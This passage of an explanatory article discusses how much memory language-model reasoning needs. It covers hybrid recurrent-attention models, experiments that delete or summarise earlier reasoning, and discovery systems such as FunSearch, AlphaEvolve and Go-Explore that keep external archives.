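| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.1 | 25.4 | 26.0 |
| RULER (finding and tracking planted items) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR (finding one of several similar passages) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
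| Frames (combining facts from several articles) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of all eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did better than full attention on all four reasoning tests but slightly worse on long texts overall, as we would expect if a fixed-size state hurts recall more than reasoning. The KDA hybrid did better than full attention on both reasoning and long texts overall, although it did worse on LongBench v2 and Frames. Many of the gaps are only a point or two, and the company that designed KDA ran the tests.

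*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) helps explain why a few attention layers can improve recall so much. In the hybrids it examined, the attention layers looked up information in the earlier text, while the recurrent layers helped work out what to look for. The recurrent layers therefore help with recall even though they don't store the details.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next also uses the three-to-one ratio, with Gated DeltaNet, and runs more than ten times as fast on contexts of over 32,000 tokens, according to *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*. Its successor, Qwen3.5, has a 397-billion-parameter version in which 45 of the 60 layers are Gated DeltaNet, according to Qwen. The fixed state of those 45 layers takes up about 94 megabytes at 2 bytes per number. A 9-billion-parameter version uses the same ratio.

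### Does any frontier model do without full attention?

The largest hybrid with published weights is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, a million-token context window, 69 recurrent (KDA) layers and 24 full-attention layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims frontier-level performance but says the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) also puts its scores on popular benchmarks close to those of the two models. So a model can come near the frontier when about three quarters of its layers are recurrent.

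Kimi K3 still relies on a growing cache. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) gives figures for a setup that splits the model across eight GPUs. The recurrent state takes about 54 megabytes per request, and the cache for the 24 attention layers takes about 27 kilobytes per token. The cache becomes larger than the state after about 2,000 tokens, and at a million tokens it reaches 27 gigabytes, 500 times the size of the state.

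In November 2026, Moonshot replaced those 24 layers in a new version, K3.1 Pro. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that the new layers use sparse attention, in which a small trained component called an indexer picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. No layer of K3.1 Pro attends to the whole text at once, so in a narrow sense the model runs without full attention. But the indexer can still pick any earlier token for the next query, so the model keeps its record of the text while reading less of it at each step. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has such an indexer, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026).

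No developer has published a frontier-level language model that runs on a fixed-size state alone. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the architecture of their best models, so we can't rule one out, but the open models suggest that none exists. Even *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), which compares three recurrent update rules, uses the same few full-attention layers in each of the 31.6-billion-parameter models it compares. *Kimi Linear* calls long-context retrieval the main bottleneck for pure linear attention.

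Models without recurrent layers can also be strong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, presents a 375-billion-parameter model with ordinary attention in all 61 layers. The model came first or second on most agent and programming tests when compared with four other open models from around the same time. Each layer has 8 KV heads with a head dimension of 128, so the model needs 250 kilobytes of cache per token, about nine times as much as Kimi K3. K3 needs less partly because it has recurrent layers and partly because its attention layers store keys and values in compressed form. The main benefit of a hybrid is thus that long texts take less memory, while its effect on ability is less clear.

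### Consulting a text and continuing a thought

The proofs about copying and lookup don't show that a fixed-size state is too small for a long search. A model that answers questions about a long text has to store everything someone might ask about, but a model working on a problem has to store only what its later steps will use, which can be very little. K3's recurrent state could hold the working storage for the low-memory searches for satisfiability and chess thousands of times over.

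The two needs overlap when a line of thought refers back to its earlier steps. The notes for the imaginary invention with 500 insights would also fit easily in that state. But to recover the exact wording of insight 212, the model has to retrieve it from the state, which is the phone-book problem again. If the harness saves the notes in a file and returns the right page, the model needs to remember only which page to request. This is the retrieval tool from the proof about recurrent models, and it leaves the state free for the current step.

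A trained model might still not work well in this way. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3's output may become highly unstable if the harness fails to return all its earlier thinking to it. Most of K3's layers are recurrent, but the company trained it with its earlier thinking always in context, so training never required it to work without that thinking.

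## How well do language models reason after most of their earlier thoughts are deleted?

Some researchers have deleted a model's earlier thinking to find out how much of it the model needs. This is the most direct test so far of the low-memory argument, because the model keeps its knowledge and has plenty of time but loses most of what it has written about the problem. Ordinary reasoning has no marks showing what to erase, unlike PENCIL's training data.

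### Thinking in chunks

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, introduced a method called Delethink. Its standard version works as follows (1K is 1,024 tokens).

1. The model reads the question and writes up to 8K tokens of reasoning.
2. If it has not finished, the software clears the context window and the KV cache.
3. The software builds a new prompt from the question, the first 100 tokens the model wrote, which may contain a plan, and the last 4K tokens.
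4. The model writes up to 4K more tokens. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until it answers or runs out of chunks.

With five chunks, the model can write 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K tokens, although its window never holds much more than 8K. The software computes new keys and values for the text carried into each new chunk, so deleted reasoning can affect later chunks only through the words that remain. A sliding window would be a weaker test, because the keys and values still in the window can contain information about text that has left it.

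The model learns to work this way through reinforcement learning. It tries many problems and gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Nobody tells it what to write at the end of a chunk, but training favours chunks that end with the information it needs later, because leaving that information out makes a wrong final answer more likely.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, to reason in chunks on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They trained a second copy with the same limit of 24K tokens but kept all of its reasoning in context. The chunked model matched or beat this copy on three sets of contest problems, including the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. It also did at least as well on science and programming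 questions, which neither model had trained on. A third copy, trained to use at most 8K tokens in total, scored 5.5 percentage points lower than the chunked model. The later chunks were therefore useful, even though the model wrote them after losing much of its earlier work.

The gap between the two 24K models widened when they could think for longer than in training. The ordinary model stopped improving at about 24K tokens, while the chunked model continued to improve up to 128K. Some of the 2025 problems took it as many as 140K tokens to solve. One likely reason is that the chunked model's window never holds more text than it did in training, whereas an ordinary model that writes 100K tokens has to process a far longer text than it handled in training.

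Some of this benefit needs no special training. When the researchers ran the ordinary 24K model in 8K chunks, its score on the 2025 paper rose by nearly 4 points, almost as much as it had gained from reinforcement learning. The gain was smaller with 16K chunks. The researchers suspect that a model tends to finish as it nears its usual length, and that short chunks remove its cues about how much it has written.

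### What deletion saves

The number of comparisons in ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length. For 96K tokens, it is about 4.8 billion per attention head. With Delethink, the same amount of thinking takes 23 chunks of at most about 34 million comparisons each, or about 770 million in total. Delethink loses part of this saving because the model has to process the carried text twice. For the 1.5B model, Delethink needs slightly more computation than ordinary reasoning below about 30K tokens and less above that. At a million tokens, it needs about one seventeenth as much.

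Aghajohari and colleagues estimated that training a model to think for an average of 94K tokens would take 27 H100-months (27 months on one Nvidia H100 processor) with the ordinary method and 7 with Delethink. They got these figures by timing single training steps, because they could not afford to train the ordinary model at that length. Their work therefore doesn't show whether ordinary training would give better answers than Delethink at 96K tokens.

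After another 150 training steps with a limit of 96K tokens, the chunked model solved 49 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, using 36K tokens on average. The 24K version did no better when allowed to run for up to 128K tokens.

### How small can the chunks be?

The researchers also trained versions with chunks of 4K and 2K tokens. Each version carried half a chunk forward into the next and could write up to 24K tokens in total. The 4K version did almost as well as the 8K version. The 2K version started much lower and stayed behind, although it improved on the untrained model.

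The trouble with 2K chunks probably comes from how little the model can write before the next interruption, rather than from how little text it carries over. In a test of R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and no Delethink training, varying the carried text between 1K and 7K tokens made almost no difference to accuracy when chunks were fixed at 8K. Models without that training also almost never reached a final answer within the limit when working in 2K chunks.

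Carrying over more text did help Qwen3 30B, a stronger model from Alibaba, on mathematics and programming. It was trained with a 256K-token window, compared with 32K for the R1-Distill models, so it may be less used to restating the information it needs.

### Models with no training for deletion

The R1-Distill models could already reason with most of their earlier thoughts deleted before any Delethink training. The table compares their accuracy at that stage, in per cent, with their accuracy in ordinary reasoning limited to 32K tokens.

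| Test | 1.5B, ordinary | 1.5B, chunks | 7B, ordinary | 7B, chunks | 14B, ordinary | 14B, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.3 | 37.2 | 54.4 | 64.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 40.5 | 47.1 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 33.9 | 34.6 | 50.7 | 50.2 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.2 | 19.9 | 37.9 | 39.7 | 51.5 | 52.2 |

With a limit of 24K tokens, the 1.5B model scored about the same either way, so its advantage in the table probably comes from thinking for longer. But extra length alone is not enough. The researchers also tried keeping all the text and forcing the model to continue by adding "Wait" whenever it finished early, which lowered the 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 from 29.3 to 24.6 per cent. In one example, the model reached the correct answer of 113, confirmed it after each of the first two interruptions, and changed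 it to 15 after the third.

The researchers lacked the budget to train larger models, so they tested Qwen3 30B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B without any training for deletion. With 16K chunks, Qwen3 matched or exceeded its usual performance, and GPT-OSS came close to its own. With 8K chunks, both did worse than usual. Deletion made few problems unsolvable. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS got 161 questions right by majority vote when it worked in chunks and 159 when it kept all its earlier thoughts, while Qwen3 got 138 either way.

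These results are encouraging for the low-memory argument because they come from much stronger models than the 1.5B one. Aghajohari and colleagues expect training to help with 8K chunks too. That is plausible, since training helped the small model, but they have not shown it for models this large.

### Crosswords

The researchers tried crosswords to find a task on which Delethink would fail. Solving a crossword requires remembering the words already filled in, because they supply letters for the others. If a model finds an answer in its first chunk and does not mention it again, the answer is soon deleted.

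On 7-by-7 grids, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 did about as well with deletion as without it. On 14-by-14 grids they did worse, but still solved some of the puzzle. Aghajohari and colleagues explain that the grid and its entries may not fit in the text carried forward.

A complete copy of the grid would fit in the carried text, which is thousands of tokens long. The grid has 196 squares, so a copy would take about 200 tokens at one token per square. Lists of possible answers could take up more room, but the models more likely lost information because they did not copy the grid before each deletion. They could not know that a deletion was coming. A model trained on crosswords with Delethink might learn to copy the grid regularly, but the researchers did not try this. The test therefore shows that models without this training lose information they need, and leaves open whether the carried text is too small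 for the task.

### Carrying a summary instead

Delethink keeps the last part of what the model wrote. *InftyThink* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models to write a summary before the deletion. To make the training data, the researchers cut DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems into segments of up to 4K tokens and had a large Llama model summarise the progress after each one. The trained model writes a segment and a summary, then starts the next segment with only the question and the latest summary.

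With this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 44.0 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 32.9 per cent after training on the same solutions in one piece. Its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 43.9 to 53.0 per cent. Larger models gained less. On MATH500, a set of easier mathematics problems, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did slightly worse with summaries, though the 32-billion-parameter model gained almost 5 points on GPQA-Diamond.

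Part of the gain may reflect a weak comparison. Many base models train mostly on texts of 4K to 8K tokens, and the ordinary versions had to reason well beyond that length. Stretching the window by rescaling how the model encodes positions improved the ordinary version, but less than summaries did. The AIME scores are also noisy. The two AIME exams in a year have 30 problems in total, and these scores average 16 attempts at each problem. Aghajohari and colleagues found that such averages can vary by several points by chance. So an 11-point gain is probably real, but the lead of about 5 points for 4K segments over 2K or 6K segments could be chance.

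Summaries worked less well without training. Yan and colleagues interrupted a 1.5B R1-Distill model every 4K tokens and had it summarise its own work. The model gained 2 points on AIME 2024, but lost 2 on MATH500 and 8 on GPQA-Diamond. Having a much larger model write the summaries recovered only part of the loss. Untrained R1-Distill models did not have this problem with Delethink, perhaps because the last few thousand tokens of a chain of thought look like any other chain of thought, while models have rarely had to continue from a summary.

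Another drawback of imitation is that a different model decides what the summaries contain. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore added reinforcement learning. The reward is based on the final answer and applies equally to every segment and summary leading up to it. The model could write up to five segments, and the summaries in its initial training data had at most about 1,000 tokens. The table compares the results with ordinary reinforcement learning.

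| Test | 1.5B, ordinary | 1.5B, summaries | 4B, ordinary | 4B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.6 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 38.8 | 50.9 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 31.0 | 35.8 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.8 | 37.5 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Average tokens written | 14,450 | 20,020 | 13,630 | 15,690 |

With summaries, the 1.5B model scored 50.9 per cent on AIME 2024. Aghajohari and colleagues started from the same model, which reached 49 per cent with Delethink's 96K limit. The training data and settings differed, so we can't tell from these scores which method is better. The models that used summaries also wrote more, which may explain some of their advantage, but they still finished sooner because their context windows stayed short. Summaries also helped the 1.5B model on two sets of programming problems, even though its reinforcement learning had used only mathematics.

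One experiment shows that the 1.5B model learned what to keep in its summaries during reinforcement learning. Before this training, replacing its summaries with those of a separate 4B model raised its AIME 2024 score from 29.5 to 32.4 per cent. Afterwards, the same replacement lowered the score from 50.9 to 48.4 per cent, so the model's own summaries had become more useful to it than the larger model's. Choosing when to summarise also helped, since the score fell by 2 to 3 points when the software interrupted the model at fixed or random lengths.

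Longer segments, which let the model keep more in memory, still generally gave better results when Yan and colleagues compared lengths of 4K, 6K and 8K tokens. The method's advantage over ordinary training was much smaller for the 4B model than for the 1.5B model, and the earlier InftyThink experiments also found smaller gains for larger models. Weaker models may have more trouble with long texts and so benefit more from deleting them. If so, these methods would save memory and time in the strongest models without making them more accurate.

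### Keeping answers and discarding the reasoning

Madaan and colleagues tested sequential refinement, in which each round starts with only the previous answer and none of the reasoning behind it. They also tested a method in which the model first writes several answers independently, for example 16. It then condenses them into a short workspace, which may be a summary of where they agree and disagree or just the two most promising answers. The model might use this workspace to write eight answers in the next round and four in the round after that, before a last attempt produces the final answer. Each new workspace replaces the old one.

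On AIME 2024, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9 per cent with a single long chain of thought, 81.5 with sequential refinement and 86.7 with parallel drafts. All three methods had the same budget of about 49,000 tokens, but this counts only the text that led to the final answer, not the drafts that the model threw away, so the parallel method generated many more tokens in total.

In a comparison on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that counted all tokens, sequential refinement reached 90.4 per cent after 17 rounds and 442,000 tokens. The parallel method reached 90.6 per cent with the same total, of which 172,000 tokens led to the final answer. The parallel method gave its answer sooner, but sequential refinement, which keeps only one current answer, did equally well for the same amount of work, as the low-memory argument would predict. The parallel method also needs little storage, since 16 Gemini answers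 of at most about 2,000 tokens each would take up about 70 kilobytes.

The choice of what to keep made a large difference. On AIME 2025, o3-mini scored 83.5 per cent when it summarised all its drafts and 72.1 per cent when the software passed on two at random. In another test, the researchers used the known solutions to choose which drafts went into the workspace. Accuracy was higher with only correct drafts than with a random choice, but it dropped sharply with only wrong ones, and more for o3-mini than for Gemini. People who had studied misleading word pairs had a similar problem. A small memory is therefore risky if the searcher can't tell good work from bad, and an external verifier would remove much of that risk.

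Training also helped here. Madaan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary reinforcement learning. It scored 67.5 per cent on AIME 2024 with a long chain of thought and 75.8 per cent with parallel drafts. Further training that included one round of drafting and distilling raised these scores to 70.0 and 80.8 per cent.

### How small is this memory?

By human standards, 4K tokens is a lot. It can hold up to 70,000 bits, over a thousand times the 62 bits needed to specify a chess master's four chunks. Ordinary text is predictable, so it holds much less than this maximum, but still far more than 62 bits. Aghajohari and colleagues put 8K tokens at nearly 20 textbook pages, so each chunk of reasoning starts with about ten pages of notes. Mathematics contestants also have paper, but few would fill ten pages on one problem. The experiments therefore support the claim that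 a model can reason well with a small stack of notes, but they don't test whether it could do so with only something like human short-term memory.

The model also gets the question back at every reset, so it doesn't need to keep its own record of the task. The question takes up little room when it is a paragraph long. If it is about a large program or a hundred documents, either the source takes up room in every chunk or the model needs some way to look things up. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that deletion could never work for tasks that depend on information from the whole of a long context. They suggest that reasoning is different, so recurrent architectures might suit it better than they suit retrieval.

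Deleting earlier thoughts may do unusually little harm on contest problems. AIME contestants have three hours for 15 problems, and the solutions fit on a page or two, so only a few intermediate results matter at any time. A model that loses one can often work it out again within a few hundred tokens, whereas a result lost in a research project might have taken weeks to find.

Long projects would also need many more resets. The longest successful Delethink runs, at about 140K tokens, had around 33. Suppose each reset has a 1 per cent chance of losing a fact the model needs at the end of a run. The fact would then survive 33 resets in 72 per cent of runs, but it would survive 1,000 resets in only about one run in 23,000. The 1 per cent is invented, and a trained model might do far better. Saving a result in a file would remove the need to carry it through every reset, but none of these experiments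 gave the model a file to write to.

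## Do AI discovery systems need to remember what they have tried?

Since 2023, AI systems have found new results in mathematics and computer science by running a language model in a loop. The model proposes a program, a verifier scores it, and a database outside the model stores the better programs for later use. These searches are closer to invention than contest problems are, because nobody knew the answers in advance. They also have an external store, which the deletion experiments lacked.

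### One cycle of FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which concerns lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to find the largest set of these lists in which no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For *n* = 2, the lists (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form such a set, and no fifth list can be added. For *n* = 8, there are 6,561 lists, and the largest set known before FunSearch contained 496.

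FunSearch looks for a program that builds the set. The program gives each list a priority, goes through the lists from highest to lowest, and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. The model has to improve only the priority function. The researchers wrote the rest of the program and a starting version of the function, which gives every list the same priority and produces a set of 256 lists for *n* = 8.

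A cycle has five steps.

1. The database consists of several separate groups of programs, or islands. The software picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It writes a prompt that contains the lower-scoring function as version 0, the higher-scoring one as version 1, and an empty heading for version 2.
3. The model writes version 2.
4. The verifier runs the new program and counts the lists in its set. It rejects programs that crash, take too long or break the rule.
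5. The software stores the program and its scores on the same island.

The model retains nothing between cycles, and its prompt contains two short functions and no list of failures. The database is far larger, but every four hours the software clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island. One experiment needed about two million programs. At a kilobyte each, they would fit in 2 gigabytes even if the software deleted none.

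The software also groups programs that have the same scores on every input. It picks each group with probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's average score and *T* falls as the island fills up, then jumps back up. A group that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked when *T* is 1 and about 22,000 times as likely when *T* is 0.1. The search therefore alternates between trying weaker programs and concentrating on the best ones.

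FunSearch found a set of size 512 for *n* = 8, as well as better rules for packing items into bins. In simulated tasks with 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the usual rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room, used 3.79 per cent more.

People held some of the memory in this work. The researchers noticed a symmetry when they read one of FunSearch's programs, then had FunSearch search only for symmetric sets. This led to a collection of 237,984 lists that improved a bound on how fast cap sets can grow. Storing the collection takes over a megabyte, but the program that generates it is a few lines long. When a solution has a pattern, a searcher can save a lot of memory by working with programs.

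### AlphaEvolve and its successors

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses the same cycle with stronger models. Its prompt contains the current program, several earlier programs with their scores, and instructions for proposing a change (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Users can add equations or scientific papers. The model outputs the passages to replace and the new text for each. The software makes the changes, the verifier scores the result, and promising programs go into the database. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch changed a single function and needed millions.

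Its database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by some characteristic and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such characteristics. An unusual program can then survive even when more ordinary ones score higher.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, which had been the fewest for any known method that also extends to larger grids. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers have since used it to prove new results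 on how hard it is to find approximate solutions to problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

The program behind the faster multiplication came from 15 successive changes. If each change had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any one proposal, a searcher that saves each success would need 1,500 proposals on average. A searcher that always starts again from the original program would have to make all 15 changes in a row, which would take about 10³⁰ attempts. This is a strong argument for saving progress, but the first searcher saves only its current program, as the low-memory argument assumes. A database becomes useful when the current program is a dead end or when a good idea combines parts of two programs.

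Other developers have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems. *CreativeBench* (2026) lists settings for running OpenEvolve for 10,000 rounds with a population of 1,000 programs, each at most 10,000 characters long. The population therefore takes up at most about 10 megabytes, and the software keeps at most about a tenth of what the model writes.

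### What happens without the earlier programs?

Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* calls the program database one of three critical components. The experiments only partly support this.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) compares versions of FunSearch on the related task of finding a set of 3,003 lists that helps construct large cap sets. Each version had five runs.

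| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island | 0 |
| No earlier programs in the prompt | 0 |
| No ready-made program around the function | 0 |

Five runs are too few to say much about success rates. If the complete system were no better than the version without earlier programs, there would still be a 22 per cent chance that both successes came from the complete system. The complete system also did better on the average size of the sets, which is stronger evidence. DeepMind later reported that AlphaEvolve also did worse when the model always received the initial program.

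The researchers also kept the database but replaced the language model with random changes to the code. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was at least 240 lists short. The model's knowledge was therefore essential, consistent with the third premise of the low-memory argument. However, none of these versions kept just one current program, so although they show that a searcher benefits from building on earlier work, they don't show how much of that work it has to store.

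*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) raises more doubt about elaborate databases. It compares ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling, in which the model never sees its earlier programs, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. Sequential sampling, in which new programs build on earlier ones, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and AlphaEvolve on four, even though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

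A possible explanation is that newer models have enough knowledge in their weights to start close to the best known result, so the search needs fewer successive improvements. If so, better knowledge reduces the need for a database of earlier programs. But the three methods had mixed results across the nine problems, so the comparison doesn't show that earlier programs are useless.

### Starting again from scratch

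In repeated independent sampling, no information passes from one attempt to the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

FunSearch found the 512-element set in 4 of 140 runs, so *p*, the chance of success per run, is about 2.9 per cent. Ten runs would have about a 25 per cent chance of finding it, 35 runs a 64 per cent chance, and 104 runs a 95 per cent chance. Each run had its own database, but the runs did not need to share anything.

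Repetition fails if *p* is zero or so small that success would take an impractical number of attempts. It also needs a verifier to tell successes from failures. And it doesn't help a model that always chooses its most probable token, because every attempt will be the same.

The formula can mislead when *p* is an average over different problems. Suppose a model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the others. With *p* at 50 per cent, the formula predicts that the model will solve 97 per cent of the problems within five attempts, but it will still have solved only half.

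One real example is *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or promoted, all of them open in August 2026. An AI agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In the benchmark run, each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none.

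Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent settings. The table includes the attempts from the benchmark run but omits seven other conjectures, which also remained unsolved.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
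| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra had already disproved problem 1 in the benchmark run, though over budget, so the further attempts added only problems 548 and 571, while total spending rose from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000. The actual limit in the benchmark run was about $550 per conjecture, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. The success on problem 548 cost less than that, so it probably came from trying again. Problem 571 may have needed the larger budget.

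The model's chance of success clearly varied between problems. Of these 192 attempts, 14 (7.3 per cent) succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be about two in a million. For the 56 unsolved problems in the table, the average chance per attempt is probably below 2 per cent.

Those problems aren't necessarily beyond AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of them had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. A stronger model, more computing time or both could explain the difference.

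The attempts probably didn't share information. Each one ran in containers without network access, so the agents could have shared notes only if someone had copied an agent's memory from one attempt to the next. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three. We would expect this variety from independent attempts, although it doesn't prove that they were independent.

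The agent had plenty of memory within an attempt. It could work for days, write files, keep notes and pass tasks to copies of itself. In earlier tests on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, an agent with these features was no more accurate than a basic one. Adamczewski and Bloom included the features anyway because future models may use them better.

Even a search system that ignores its failed attempts may need external storage to hold a single candidate solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved with an 18-page proof. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines, largely because it also had to include a proof of a deep result that the original could cite. At ten tokens a line, that is 12 million tokens.

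### Go-Explore and the archive of places

Starting again is especially wasteful when every attempt has to repeat many steps before reaching anything new. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring any points. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program scored zero in the game.

Later programs received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places, which helped but caused another problem. Suppose a program explores part of a corridor on the left and then switches to one on the right. By the time it finishes there, it may have forgotten how to get back to where it left off in the left corridor. The entrance is already familiar, so no bonus draws it back. Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues called this detachment when they introduced Go-Explore in 2019.

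They also described a problem they called derailment. Programs explore by taking some actions at random, but those actions can prevent a program from returning to a promising place. If 1 per cent of actions are random, a program has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of taking 500 actions in a row without a random one.

Go-Explore solves both problems with an archive. It shrinks each screen to a picture of 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey, and treats screens with the same picture as one place. For each place, it keeps a saved game from the best route so far. It then picks a place, favouring those it has rarely visited, reloads the saved game and plays on at random. If it reaches a new place or finds a better route to an old one, it updates the archive. Afterwards, the researchers train a neural network to follow the best routes reliably without the archive.

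Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, nearly four times the previous best for a program. The average rose to over 650,000 when the researchers told the system to identify places by facts such as the character's position, the room and the keys held. Its best result was nearly 18 million, compared with a human record of 1.2 million. On *Pitfall!*, another Atari game, Go-Explore averaged almost 60,000 points when given this kind of information, while earlier programs that learned without human demonstrations had never scored above zero.

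This is the clearest case of a search succeeding because it kept a record of earlier work. The archive helped because the score was no guide for long stretches, so a searcher with only one current candidate could not tell which places were worth returning to. The memory could be small, since each picture takes up only 33 bytes and the saved game adds little. The choice of what to record made a large difference, raising the score from 43,000 to 650,000 points. Reloading a game is easier than restoring a laboratory experiment, so the same method may not work outside simulations.

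### One script for a hundred puzzles

Memory can also carry lessons from one problem to the next. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) gave language models notes that the models could revise as they worked through a test. After answering each question, the same model could add, correct or delete notes, without seeing the right answer. In another version, the software first found the three most similar earlier questions, and the model used them to update its notes before answering.

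One test used 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 10 | 12 |
| Better instructions but no notes | 19 | 10 |
| Copies of similar earlier answers | 6 | 11 |
| Notes | 93 | 14 |
| Notes and similar earlier answers | 99 | 14 |

Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a Python script that tries every combination, saved it in its notes, and reused it for almost every later puzzle. Claude kept doing the arithmetic itself, so it had no such script to save.

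The script itself searches with little memory. Four numbers have 24 orders, with 64 ways to choose three operations and five ways to place the brackets, so there are at most 7,680 expressions. A computer can test them one at a time in well under a second. GPT-4o could already write Python, so it would not have needed the notes if it had written the script afresh for each puzzle. Here the notes helped because the model rarely used an ability it already had.

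On other tests the benefit was less clear. Claude's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 23 to 50 per cent with notes, but better instructions alone raised it to 37. GPT-4o's score on engineering questions fell from 53 to 44 per cent. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini gained little because they produced too few correct solutions, and their notes filled with flawed methods.

### Does novelty need a record of what exists?

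A searcher can produce something new without a list of what already exists. FunSearch's prompts contained two earlier functions and no survey of known cap sets. To recognise that the result was new, the researchers only needed to know the size of the largest known set. For *n* = 8 that was 496 lists, so any larger set had to be new. A single number is also enough whenever the aim is to beat a record score.

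When a problem has no score to beat, someone has to compare the result with earlier work. For the Erdős problems, Bloom tracked which conjectures were still open, and the agent had an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. At 10,000 tokens each, the papers would total nearly 5 billion tokens, far too many for a context window. A model's weights contain some of this knowledge, but not exact copies of every paper or anything published after training. The full record therefore belongs in an external archive, and the searcher needs only the closest matches in working memory.

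The software can also check for novelty without showing the model the record of earlier attempts. OpenEvolve turns each program into a list of numbers and rejects a new program if its similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.99. This catches near-copies but not old ideas in different code. Putting earlier work into the prompt can lower performance. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o scored 6 per cent when its prompt included copies of earlier answers, compared with 19 per cent when it had the same kind of instructions and no memory.

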